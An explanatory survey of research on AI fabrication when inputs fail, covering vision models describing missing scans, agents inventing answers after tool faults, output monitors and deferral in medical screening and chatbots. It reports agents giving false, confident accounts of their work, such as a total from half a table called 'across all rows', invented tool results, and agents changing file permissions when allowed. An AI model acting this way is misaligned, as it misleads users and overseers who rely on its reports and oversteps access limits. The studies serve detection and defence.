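The medical replies could do harm by giving false reassurance or by reporting disease without evidence. GPT-5 wrote a normal report for a chest X-ray it had never received, while Gemini 3 Pro reported a stroke from a brain scan that was also missing. The team also asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times each. "Normal" was a common answer, but the model diagnosed a disease much more often, including melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. These prompts falsely stated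 that one image was attached, which resembles a real fault in which an app notes that the user has added a file but the file then fails to load.

Small changes in wording had large effects. A standard instruction to base statements on "the visual evidence in the data" raised the mirage rate of most models to between 90 and 100 per cent. The companies' own chat apps acknowledged missing images more often than the same models did when other programs called them directly, so the apps probably contain an extra safeguard. But adding a line such as "Number of attachments: 1" raised the apps' mirage rates to similar levels.

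Asadi and colleagues also tested the effect of telling a model that the image is missing. They gave GPT-5.1 questions from three benchmarks without the images. One version of the prompt still referred to an image, and the other added that the image had been removed and asked for a best guess. GPT-5.1 did worse on all three benchmarks when told the image was missing. On the benchmark that spans 30 academic subjects, it scored lower in 23 of them when told, and higher in only five.

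The team hypothesizes that a model proceeding as if an image were there picks up subtle patterns in the questions, while a model told to guess answers more cautiously. They acknowledge that this is only a hypothesis, and the added sentence changed two things at once by telling the model the image was missing and asking for a guess with reasons. Both versions required an answer, so the comparison cannot show how often a model that knew the image was missing would have declined. It does show that telling a model the truth about its input can lower its benchmark score, which gives developers an incentive not to.

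Other missing-image tests have produced very different numbers. In 2025 OpenAI removed the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5*, the earlier model o3 gave confident answers about the absent charts 86.7 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for GPT-5. Siddharth Vohra, a master's student at Carnegie Mellon University, collected nearly 11,700 replies from Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini to questions about absent medical images, using 12 imaginary patients of different ages, sexes and races. *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, 2026) reports that the models declined about 82 per cent of the time and invented a diagnosis in the other 18 per cent.

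That 18 per cent is an average, and the rate varied widely between cases. According to Vohra, when a 65-year-old white man asked about a mole, Claude mentioned melanoma in nearly every reply. When asked about a chest X-ray, GPT-5 named sarcoidosis, a rare inflammatory disease, for about 77 per cent of young Black patients. Without an image, the models seem to have based their diagnoses on the description of the patient.

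The three tests used different questions, prompts and scoring rules, so none of their results (9, 18 and 60 per cent) is a general rate. An operator who wants to know how often a product makes up the contents of missing images has to test it with that product's own prompts.

The newest evidence isn't reassuring, though it covers much stronger models. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Science Edge Evaluation*, removed the images from 1,116 questions about laboratory results and gave the remaining text to 28 models, including GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5. Only 9.2 per cent of the 31,248 replies cited the missing evidence and withheld an answer, though the rate varied widely between models. This criterion is stricter than the Stanford team's, which also accepted a hedged answer. The prompt also asked for an answer, and the text of some questions contained useful clues,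 so the other 90.8 per cent were certainly not all mirages. But a scientist whose gel image failed to upload would usually have received a result with no mention of the problem.

### A correct answer is weak evidence that the picture arrived

Some of these answers are correct. In the Stanford tests, GPT-5.1 correctly answered 456 of 1,042 multiple-choice questions (44 per cent) about microscope images without seeing the images. With the images it scored 61.5 per cent, so it kept about 71 per cent of its score without them. Across four models and six benchmarks, the average share kept was between 70 and 80 per cent. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, an October 2026 paper, reports a similar result for a separate set of 4,751 questions.

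For 2,190 of the questions (46 per cent) in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), at least one of the five models tested gave a correct answer without the image.

Asadi and colleagues took a small language model that cannot process images and trained it on the text of 100,000 questions about chest X-rays. On test questions it had not seen, it beat every leading image model and outscored radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

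Operators therefore can't count on bad answers to reveal that image uploads have failed. Users would still receive fluent answers, a fair number of them correct, and nobody checks live answers against an answer key. Reading the model's explanation would not help either, because a mirage includes the same kind of visual detail as a real observation.

*Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) hypothesises that a model answering questions about a missing image sometimes relies on clues in the question alone, and sometimes builds an internal representation of a picture that isn't there. Simple classifiers could identify mirage-like replies from the activations of two open models, and did so best on radiology questions, which offer few textual clues. If the hypothesis is right, rewriting questions to remove the clues would address only the answers that rely on them.

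An operator doesn't have to settle that question, because the software that sends requests to the model can check for the image first. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) proposes reusing the check that already catches blank or noisy pictures. The software replaces a missing image with an all-black one, and the check triggers a refusal. This works whether the request left out the image or the file failed to load. It can't catch a picture of the wrong patient, because that picture is neither blank nor noisy.

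### Tools that fail openly and tools that fail quietly

Unlike a picture, which either arrives or doesn't, a tool can return something partly right. An *agent* is a language model that works through a task by calling software tools, for example to read a file or query a database. It may make a dozen calls before it answers.

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, deliberately broke those tools. They wrote 30 multi-step tasks, built a working computer environment with real files and databases, and introduced nine types of fault. Every task had another route to the right answer. Four agents made a total of 2,100 runs with faults, and a separate model compared each final answer with the known correct one.

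The agents reached the right answer in 45.6 per cent of these runs. In 37.1 per cent they failed honestly, by reporting that the data was unavailable or by giving no result. The other 17.3 per cent ended in a *fabrication*, a wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in about 6 per cent of its runs and Llama 3.1 8B in 26 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached the right answer nearly as often as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often, so a high success rate does not reliably predict how an agent fails.

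The type of fault mattered even more than the agent:

| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Failed honestly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truncated or otherwise degraded data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Database locked | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

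The 38.3 per cent figure probably understates the danger of partial data. In 84 of the 307 runs where this fault occurred, it changed nothing, for instance because the result had only one row and there was nothing to cut.

When agents were refused access, they mostly failed honestly, but they gave very few correct answers because they rarely found the other route. Kaynar and colleagues normally blocked agents from changing a file's permissions, and when they lifted that block, DeepSeek's success rate on these faults rose from 9.7 to 81.9 per cent. An operator might well prefer an honest failure to an agent that overrides access restrictions on its own initiative.

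### A total from half the rows

In one run, an agent had to add up the revenue in a table. The tool returned only half of the rows, with no error message. The agent added those rows correctly and reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00". The true total was 48,750, so the answer left out about a third of the revenue.

The arithmetic was right, and every figure in it came from the table. Only the phrase "across all rows" was false, and nothing in the tool's reply contradicted it. To catch the mistake, the agent would have had to ask how many rows the table contained and compare that with the number it had received. An error message would have prompted that check, but the tool returned half the table without one, and the result looked like a complete, shorter table.

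Kaynar and colleagues call this *silent ingestion*, meaning that the agent accepts faulty data as soon as it arrives and builds on it. The records don't fit another explanation they considered, in which an agent retries a broken tool until it runs short of steps and then makes something up. When a tool returned partial or malformed data, agents repeated the call at most once in 91 per cent of runs, and 27.8 per cent of those runs ended in fabrication. The rate was only 7 per cent among runs where an agent retried a visibly failing call three or more times.

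The retry figures alone prove little, because agents retry most when the fault is obvious. In a more convincing experiment, the team kept the task, the tool and the moment of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned. Misleading partial data led to fabrication in 35.2 per cent of runs, an empty result in 19.8 per cent and an explicit refusal in 16.0 per cent. The refusal cut DeepSeek's fabrication rate from 25 per cent to zero but made little difference for the smallest Llama model.

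Truncation was much less dangerous in another experiment. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for single values, such as an account balance, and had the tool return unusable data. When the tool's reply broke off before the balance, the model misled the user in only 3.5 per cent of cases. An agent can still add up the numbers in half a table, but a missing balance is obvious. When the placeholder "[REDACTED]" replaced the balance, the model misled the user in 45.3 per cent of cases. Misleading answers included passing the placeholder on as the balance and inventing a policy against giving out balances. The model never misled the user when the tool returned an error status.

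### What agents notice

You can't tell from a fabricated answer whether the agent missed the fault or saw it and carried on. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) measured separately whether agents noticed faults. Six models worked through 24 tasks, such as booking travel or managing files, and one tool call in each faulty trial went wrong. Three kinds of fault produced an explicit error. In the fourth, the call appeared to succeed but returned a wrong result, such as a number that was 20 to 60 per cent off or a list with an item missing. Another model then judged from the agent's next message whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

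Agents flagged 91.3 per cent of the explicit errors and 58.8 per cent of the plausible wrong values, but also 26.8 per cent of results that were fine. If one result in 20 were a plausible wrong value, an agent checking 1,000 results would flag about 29 of the 50 wrong ones and about 255 of the 950 good ones. Only about one flag in ten would point to a real fault, so an operator who sent every flag to a person would soon have a queue of mostly false alarms.

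Even with corrupted values, the agents left files, bookings and so on in the expected state about as often as in fault-free runs. But a wrong value that an agent only reads can end up in its report to the user without affecting its actions, and the report is where a silent failure does harm.

Kraishan tested three pairs of models, each with a reasoning model and an ordinary one from the same family. The reasoning models flagged faults 9.3 percentage points less often but changed their next action after a fault 10.4 points more often. Overall, they recovered no more often than the ordinary models. The lower flagging rate fits the AbstentionBench finding that reasoning training made models less willing to abstain, but three pairs is a small sample, and only the Qwen pair showed a clear difference on its own.

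It also seems to contradict Kaynar and colleagues, who found that fabrication rose from 17.3 to 25.6 per cent when they stopped their agents from writing out any reasoning before each action. But Kaynar and colleagues compared some written reasoning with none, while Kraishan compared models given a long thinking phase with related models that could still comment on what they were doing. A little written reasoning may be enough for a model to catch an odd result, and further reasoning may go mostly into deciding what to do next.

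None of the agents in these experiments is close to the current frontier. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, Kraishan's models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, are from 2025 or earlier, and Gemini 2.5 Flash is several generations behind Gemini 4. DeepSeek-V4 is newer and fabricated least overall, but it still fabricated in 27.2 per cent of its runs with partial data. Today's best models could fabricate much less often.

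### Noticing a fault and admitting it

Kraishan tried to remedy this in one pair of models by adding a line to the prompt that asked the agent to check the result after every call. It had no measurable effect. Detection of plausible wrong values went from 60.6 to 59.6 per cent.

Another study from late 2026 seems to show the opposite, that a short addition to the prompt can prevent most wrong answers. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, studied faults in APIs, the interfaces through which one program requests data from another. Suppose an agent asks a catalogue how many samples meet two conditions but gets one filter's name slightly wrong. Many APIs ignore a filter they don't recognise, count everything that meets the other condition, and report success. The researchers sent plausible mistakes like this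 to 15 public research APIs, and 11 failed silently at least once, in one case returning a count 691 times too large.

They then had agents answer counting questions while the API malfunctioned, and ran a separate check that could detect the fault. The table gives the percentage of faulty runs that ended in a wrong count.

| What happens when the check fails | Seven open models (average) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
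| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (no check) | 74.0 | 89.4 | 62.3 | 59.0 |
| The agent gets a warning | 70.1 | 11.3 | 53.9 | 63.2 |
| The agent gets a warning and may say "cannot be determined" | 18.2 | 2.3 | 35.9 | 45.1 |
| The software withholds the count | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.4 |

In the second row, the open models mostly gave the suspect number anyway, even though they had registered the warning. Their stated confidence fell from 1.00 on fault-free runs to 0.43, and 40 per cent of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. The models lacked an acceptable alternative to giving a number, and one sentence in the prompt supplied it.

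So the two studies addressed different problems. Kraishan added a line asking agents to find a fault in data that looked normal, but gave them no new way to find it. Dip and colleagues told agents about the fault, and the permission helped them admit it. Permission without the warning barely helped, with 73.3 per cent of answers still wrong.

Sethi and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Their most effective remedy was an instruction to begin every reply with either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED", which cut misleading replies from 14.10 to 0.87 per cent. When they told the model to verify the data but gave it no set way to report failure, 6.54 per cent of replies were still misleading. The remedy required no outside check, but in their tests the model's input already contained evidence of the failure, as an empty field or a string of garbage. None of the nine agent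 frameworks (ready-made software for building agents) they examined included instructions for the model on what to do when a tool failed. Instructions help much less when the data looks normal. Kaynar and colleagues added an instruction never to fabricate, and it reduced fabrication after explicit errors but not after truncated data, where the rate went from 38 to 40 per cent.

Other software can also read the status line without interpreting the prose. More than 99 per cent of the replies the model marked FAILED were honest reports, but nearly half of those without a status line were fabrications, so a missing line is a reason to stop the answer.

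Operators shouldn't rely on permission alone, as results from the GPT-5.6 models show. These were the most recent agents in these tool experiments, though still behind GPT-6. Permission nearly solved the problem for Sol, but Luna was still wrong 45.1 per cent of the time. Permission also caused false abstentions, and the share of fault-free tasks answered correctly across the three models fell from 92.1 per cent without a check to 78.7 per cent. When told to run the check themselves, the models almost stopped giving wrong counts but answered only 20.4 per cent of the fault-free tasks correctly, compared with 98.1 per cent when the software made the decision.

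### Checking answers against what the tools returned

Software can compare an agent's answer with the record of its tool calls. The most basic check is whether any call took place. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) analysed records from 13 agents, most of them models from 2024 and early 2025 such as GPT-4o, working with simulated weather, calendar, medical and shopping tools. Depending on the model, 0 to 42.5 per cent of the records contained invented results from tools the agent had never run. Much of the fault lay in the surrounding program, which let a model write a tool request and a final answer in the same message, then accepted the answer without running the request.

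Next, software can check whether the figures in the answer appear in the tool outputs. Kaynar and colleagues built a monitor that does this in stages:

1. It picks out the main figures in the answer and objects if none of them occurs in any tool output.
2. If the answer has no figure to check, it asks the agent to restate the result.
3. For a total, average or count, it repeats the calculation from the rows that the agent retrieved.
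4. A language model then checks whether the answer addresses the question that the user asked.

The agent may revise its answer once after an objection. The monitor also supervises the agent's steps after any visible error. The monitor raised the share of correct answers from 45.6 to 56.3 per cent and reduced fabrication from 17.3 to 10.8 per cent. An earlier version, which only used a language model to judge whether the answer was fabricated, rejected 39 correct answers along with 46 wrong ones.

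The total of 32,000 passes every stage of the monitor, because the monitor would add up the same rows that the agent received. With truncated data, the full monitor lowered fabrication only from 38.3 to 32.1 per cent, and the stages that use no language model did not lower it at all. Step supervision rarely helped, because it starts only after a visible error. These checks can confirm that an answer agrees with the tool's output, but not that the output was complete.

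They can also miss a faulty request. Gurram changed one detail in an agent's first tool call, for example by replacing London with Manchester in a weather request. The tool still worked, and the agent accurately reported the temperature it returned, but for the wrong city. This raised the share of wrong answers from 52.4 to 74.5 per cent. A panel of three language models, which judged the answers against short descriptions of each task, detected an increase of only 2.5 points. Gurram's own checker did much better because it worked out from each question which call the agent should have made. It could do this because the questions followed fixed templates, unlike those of real users.

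Detecting an incomplete or misdirected result requires information from outside that result. Dip and colleagues get this information by sending the API extra queries. For example, if a catalogue has 120 frozen samples, 30 of them from 2024, a correct API returns 30 for "frozen and from 2024" and 90 for "frozen and not from 2024", which add up to the 120 it returns for "frozen". If the API ignores the year, the first two queries each return 120. Their sum is then 240 instead of 120, so the software can detect an error without having the right answer.

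The method misses errors that are consistent across queries. If a search for samples labelled "mouse" also matches "mouse-derived", the count is too high, but the opposite query leaves out the same samples, so the two counts still add up to the expected total. Dip and colleagues wrote six new types of fault after finishing the method. It reduced wrong answers on these from 61.1 to 24.5 per cent, compared with 1.7 per cent on the faults it was designed for. It also withheld some correct counts, so correct answers fell from 38.9 to 19.0 per cent.

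Almost all of the method's reduction in errors comes from declining to answer. When a quarter of calls are faulty, agents using it answer 67 per cent of questions and get 3.3 per cent of those answers wrong. Without it, they answer 90 per cent and get 24.6 per cent of those wrong. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong one loses four (L = 4) and declining loses none, agents score about 56 per 100 questions with the method and about minus 21 without it. The researchers also tried having the software replace a bad count with one obtained another way. On the six new faults, this recovered more correct answers, but 49 of the replacement counts were wrong and labelled as verified.

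The models recovered much more often when the software reported the fault. For APIs that publish a list of valid filter names, Dip and colleagues had the software reject any request with an unlisted name before it was sent. The agent then received an error instead of a plausible number, and could look for the right name and try again. When the seven open models used nine real APIs with documentation that got one filter name wrong, SilentGuard, the researchers' full system, raised correct answers from 3.5 to 69.5 per cent. The name check, which is part of SilentGuard, did just as well alone. The check can't help where the filters are inside a free-text search string, as they are on some of these APIs.

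## Eye screening in Thai clinics: refusing to grade a poor photograph

Software that rejects bad input can prevent a made-up answer, but someone still has to deal with the rejected case. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial of Google's AI eye-screening system in Thailand, where that person was usually a nurse with a full waiting room. The study is old for AI research, and the system only classified images, but it is still useful because the researchers watched what people did after the software rejected a photograph.

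The system looked for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness if not caught early. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), Thailand had about 4.5 million patients and only 200 retinal specialists. Its health ministry wanted to screen 60 per cent of people with diabetes every year.

### From a slow answer to a fast refusal

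Before the trial, a nurse photographed the patient's retinas and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere. Most nurses told Beede and colleagues that they could spot the disease but not judge how severe it was. They typically emailed normal-looking photographs in batches covering several weeks, and the specialist replied one or two weeks later. Some nurses sent worrying photographs by instant message and usually got an answer within days, sometimes hours. The whole process could take up to ten weeks.

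Google's system could in principle give a result in under ten minutes, with over 90 per cent accuracy. Google installed it in 11 clinics, which the researchers visited regularly over eight months (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). When it worked well, it sped up screening. Beede said that one nurse, who had screened 1,000 patients on her own, was "unstoppable" with it.

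But the system rejected more than a fifth of the photographs. Google had trained it on high-quality scans and set a minimum standard for image quality, because a blur or a dark patch can hide the features needed for a diagnosis. The clinics often could not meet that standard. Nurses were scanning dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. The cameras varied too. *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras*, which used photographs from Thailand's national screening programme, lists cameras with resolutions from 2 to 18 megapixels.

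A patient whose photograph the software rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone who had no car or couldn't easily get time off work. The nurses were frustrated, especially when they could see no sign of disease in the rejected photograph, and they sometimes lost time retaking or editing it. The software also had to upload each photograph over a slow connection. At one clinic, patients had been waiting since 6 a.m., and the staff screened only ten of them in the first two hours.

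NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* reports that some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because an on-the-spot referral could take so much of their time and money. Those patients presumably went back to the slow route, and no measure of the system's accuracy includes them.

### Who paid for the caution

Rejecting an unclear photograph is defensible. It is much better than inventing a reading, as language models later did for scans they had not been given. A patient whose disease is missed can lose their sight, so the penalty for an error (L) in Chow's rule was high. That justifies a strict threshold if the penalty for not answering (c) is low.

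In a laboratory, c is close to zero because researchers can drop an unreadable photograph from the test, and accuracy on the rest usually goes up. In the clinic, c included a day's lost wages, a journey and an appointment with one of very few specialists, and the people who chose the threshold bore none of this.

A rough calculation shows how badly automatic referral would have scaled. Screening 60 per cent of 4.5 million patients means 2.7 million screenings a year. If one patient in five needed a specialist appointment because of a poor photograph, that would add 540,000 appointments, or 2,700 for each of the 200 specialists. That is more than ten every working day, before anyone has treated a diseased eye. (The true number would probably be lower, since the rejection rate counts photographs, not patients, and a second attempt sometimes works.)

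Beede writes that the team changed the study's rules so that eye specialists reviewed rejected photographs alongside the patient's medical records, and referred the patient only if necessary. This lowered c for the patient, and because the threshold stayed the same, the software was no more likely to misread a picture. Specialists still had to spend time on these cases, but reviewing a photograph takes less time than an appointment. In effect, the clinics went back to the old arrangement for the fifth of photographs that the software rejected.

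Okolo (2020), in *AI in the "Real World"*, argues that the team should have involved nurses and patients during development, because they could have warned about these problems. That seems right. Even without consulting them, the team could have run a week's photographs from the clinics through the quality filter, which would probably have revealed the rejection rate before any patient had to travel.

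Later results were better. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports on 7,651 Thai patients screened between December 2018 and March 2020. For disease that threatened vision, the system's accuracy was 94.7 per cent. Regional specialists checked every image as a safeguard, so the results do not settle how the system would do alone. The clinics referred 31.5 per cent of patients, but that figure combines those with signs of disease, those with poor eyesight and those whose photographs the system could not grade. Google Research has since reported more than one million screenings with partners in India, Thailand and Australia.

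### Learning to defer

A quality filter checks whether the software can read a photograph, but not whether a specialist would do better with it. *Learning to defer* means training a system to decide which cases to hand to a person, using records of how well the AI and people did on earlier cases.

Suppose the software has a 70 per cent chance of being right about a scan. If radiologists get scans of that kind right only 60 per cent of the time, passing it to a radiologist makes a mistake more likely, even though the software's confidence is low. If the software has a 90 per cent chance and radiologists get 98 per cent right, passing it on makes a mistake less likely, even though the software's confidence is fairly high. That improvement may still not be worth the radiologist's time.

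Deferring to a person can be more accurate than either the model or the person alone only if the two make different mistakes. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which software and volunteers judged whether wildlife photographs contained an animal. The software was right 97.2 per cent of the time and individual volunteers 96.1 per cent. Choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would have given 99.4 per cent.

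The best-known medical method of this kind is CoDoC, short for Complementarity-driven Deferral-to-Clinical Workflow. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, describe it in detail, and *Nature Medicine* published the work in 2023. CoDoC is a small extra program that works with an existing diagnostic AI and never looks at the scan itself. It learns from three facts about each past case:

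- the diagnostic AI's confidence score;
- what the clinicians decided;
- whether the patient turned out to have the disease, for example from a biopsy.

For a new patient, CoDoC needs only the score. It either accepts the AI's result or sends the scan to clinicians, who read it without the AI.

The rule depends on which side of the AI's own cut-off the score falls. Below the cut-off, the AI's result is always "no disease". Clinicians can improve on that only by catching a cancer, and can make it worse only by recalling a healthy patient. So for each score below the cut-off, CoDoC defers if

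λ × (share of all cancers that have this score and that clinicians catch) > (1 − λ) × (share of all healthy patients who have this score and whom clinicians recall).

Above the cut-off, the AI's result is always "disease", so CoDoC weighs the healthy patients clinicians would clear against the cancers they would miss. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much finding cancers matters compared with sparing healthy people a recall.

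Suppose λ = ½ and the records cover 200 cancers and 10,000 healthy women. In a band of scores just below the cut-off, clinicians caught six cancers (3 per cent of the total) and recalled 40 healthy women (0.4 per cent of the total). CoDoC would send these scans to clinicians. In a much lower band, clinicians caught no cancers and recalled 50 healthy women, so the AI's all-clear should stand.

Real records contain few cancers, so one cancer caught by chance could change the decision for a whole band of scores. CoDoC therefore smooths the figures across neighbouring scores. This worked better than searching for the best thresholds when the set of past cases was small, and gave nearly identical results when it was large.

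Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on the past mammograms of 25,856 women in England, where two radiologists normally read each scan and a third may settle disagreements. CoDoC matched this double reading at detecting cancer and reduced recalls from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women. Human readings fell by about two thirds, from 2.1 to 0.7 per case. The paper also reports 25 per cent fewer false positives, although its figures for healthy women correctly cleared (96.1 per cent with double reading and 96.9 per cent with CoDoC) imply a reduction closer to one fifth.

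The results for tuberculosis were less uniform. The team applied CoDoC to five commercial systems that read chest X-rays from Bangladesh. It cut false positives by 5 to 15 per cent for three of them and did not improve the other two. Even letting CoDoC learn from the test cases themselves, an unfair advantage, barely helped. These two systems were much better than the radiologists, and their confidence scores could not be used to find a group of X-rays that radiologists read more accurately than the systems did. Asking a person when a model is unsure does not help if the person is less likely to be right about the same cases.

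All these tests were simulations on old records, and Google DeepMind (2023) called the medical setting "hypothetical". The clinicians made their decisions without knowing that software would later select some of their cases to defer. CoDoC's figures are based on the assumption that they would have decided the same way if they had known.

### What people do when an AI defers

Bondi and colleagues tested that assumption with wildlife photographs from the Serengeti. Heat and wind often set off the cameras, so about seven pictures in ten contain no animal. Distant or camouflaged animals are also easy to miss. The software deferred on the roughly 1 per cent of pictures whose confidence scores fell in an uncertain middle range. The team estimated that this would cut the time people spent sorting pictures from 302 hours a month to about three.

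The researchers showed 80 of the deferred pictures to each of 198 people, nearly all of whom presumably had no special knowledge of wildlife. Each person saw 20 pictures with no message, 20 with a note that the AI had deferred, 20 with the AI's prediction, and 20 with both. The researchers chose the pictures so that the AI was right about exactly half of them. The table gives the participants' accuracy. The two figures in the last column are estimates based on the paper's averages.

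| | AI's prediction hidden | AI's prediction shown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No mention of deferral | 58.4% | about 56.6% |
| Note that the AI had deferred | 61.9% | about 59% |

The note alone raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points. Bondi and colleagues think people took it as a sign that the picture was difficult and concentrated harder, but they did not measure how long anyone spent looking, so this is a guess.

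Showing the prediction lowered accuracy overall. Without a deferral note, it raised accuracy by 5.1 points on pictures the AI had classified correctly and lowered it by 8.7 points on the others, probably because people and the AI struggled with the same pictures. Most people already agreed with the AI when it was right, so they had little to gain from seeing its prediction, but when it was wrong they were close to guessing and easier to mislead.

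If those two effects stayed the same, showing the prediction would start to help once the AI was right on more than 63 per cent of the deferred cases (8.7 ÷ 13.8). Before the team balanced the sample, the AI was right on 57.7 per cent of the pictures it deferred, so showing its predictions in normal use would still have done slight harm, but less than in the experiment.

Bondi and colleagues doubt that these exact results would hold for other tasks or for experts. They gave the same survey to two people who work with Serengeti pictures, and the deferral note helped both, but that sample is too small to show much. A radiologist may also react differently from an online participant paid a flat £7.

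### What to put in a deferral message

On this evidence, a deferral message should say plainly that the AI has declined to assess the case, because a clinician who finds an unexplained scan in the ordinary queue has no reason to give it extra attention. The message should usually leave out the AI's tentative diagnosis, at least until the clinician has recorded an opinion.

Software can hold back its result so that it doesn't influence doctors' initial readings, and still use it later to flag a scan. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the scan went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it.

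A deferral message should probably include the reason for deferring, which is different from a diagnosis. A nurse who learns that the lower half of a photograph is too dark can close the blinds and try again, which may solve the problem. If the photograph is clear but the signs are ambiguous, another one will only keep the patient waiting. Bondi and colleagues did not test messages with reasons, so the case for including reasons rests on the same logic as the shop assistant's explanations of what was missing.

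Patients need to know the reason too. "We couldn't get a clear picture" and "we found something" can lead to the same appointment, but a patient who confuses them may spend weeks worrying about a disease that nobody has detected.

### Letting AI decide how many people look at a scan

The strongest recent evidence comes from breast screening, where AI has mostly been used to decide how much human attention each scan gets. The main trial, MASAI, randomly assigned women in Sweden's screening programme to AI-supported reading or to the usual reading by two radiologists. The AI scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*.

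This form of deferral is safer than CoDoC's because at least one radiologist always looks and can still catch a cancer that the AI wrongly scores low. However, it saves less work. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, reports a 44 per cent reduction in reading workload, with cancer detection rising from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women.

The number of *interval cancers*, which are found between screenings, is a better measure of how well screening works than the number of cancers found at screening, since some of those might never have caused harm. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported this measure for a trial of AI-supported screening. The trial included 105,934 women, and the rate was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without,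 according to HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026). The difference, about 11 women in a group of 53,000, was not statistically significant, but the trial aimed to show that AI-supported reading was not appreciably worse, and it did.

Screening with AI also caught 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent for standard reading, and both correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of healthy women, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). The AI both chose the number of readers and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so the trial cannot show how much of the benefit came from the routing. The marks are a kind of prediction, and Bondi's volunteers did better without predictions. The two results are compatible because MASAI's radiologists had help with every scan, including the many on which the AI was reliable,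 while the volunteers saw only pictures that were hard for the AI.

A rule that depends on an AI's score also depends on the software version. *Performance across different versions* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one on past scans. The older version gave the top score to 87.1 per cent of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5 per cent. Both versions gave it to about 45 per cent of interval cancers, so more than half of those scans would have gone to a single reader under MASAI's rule. An update can change which women get a second reader even if the rule stays the same, so a hospital should check the effect before installing it.

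*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of research from 2015 to 2025, notes that only one randomised trial, in one country and with one AI system, had shown higher cancer detection. More trials are now under way or reporting. In December 2026, *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) described ScreenTrustMRI, a trial that used AI to pick out women who had clear mammograms but a high risk of cancer. The rate of "early detection failure" among those who then had an MRI was less than one fifth of the rate among those who did not. The AI sent patients to a better test instead of a second reader, which may help more when the mammogram does not show the tumour.

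England launched a larger trial in November 2026. It will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years and cost £10 million, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Yesil (2026), in *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*, writes that 30 screening sites will test whether software can replace the second human reader. The Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the trial in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, but warned that it would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

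## Customer-service chatbots: apologise, invent an answer or fetch a person

A nurse in one of the Thai clinics could at least send a rejected photograph to a specialist. A bank customer with a problem that the chatbot can't handle may get the same apology several times and never reach a person. About 37 per cent of the US population used a bank's chatbot in 2022, according to *Chatbots in consumer finance*, a 2023 report by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator for products such as loans and credit cards.

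### How a scripted apology works

A classic chatbot has a fixed list of *intents*, or things a customer might want, such as "report a lost card". Each has a prepared response. Software trained on example sentences gives every intent a confidence score based on the customer's message, and the bot sends the response for the highest-scoring intent. If every score is below a threshold the developers chose, the bot instead sends a scripted reply, such as "Sorry, I didn't understand. Please try again."

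Suppose a customer writes "I need to add my daughter to my credit card". The scores are 0.46 for "add a credit card", 0.21 for "report a lost card" and less for everything else. The customer gets the apology if the threshold is 0.6, but at 0.4 the bot starts registering a new card. As in Chow's rule, there is a tradeoff, because a higher threshold leads to fewer wrong actions but more needless apologies.

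The apology is older than chatbots, and *An Analysis of Dialogue Repair in Virtual Voice Assistants* (2023) traces "I'm sorry, I didn't hear that, let's try again" to early telephone systems. Those systems did little to help callers who hadn't understood the question, and the callers often stayed silent. Fixed wording is still useful where somebody needs to check every word in advance, as in messages to users at risk of suicide.

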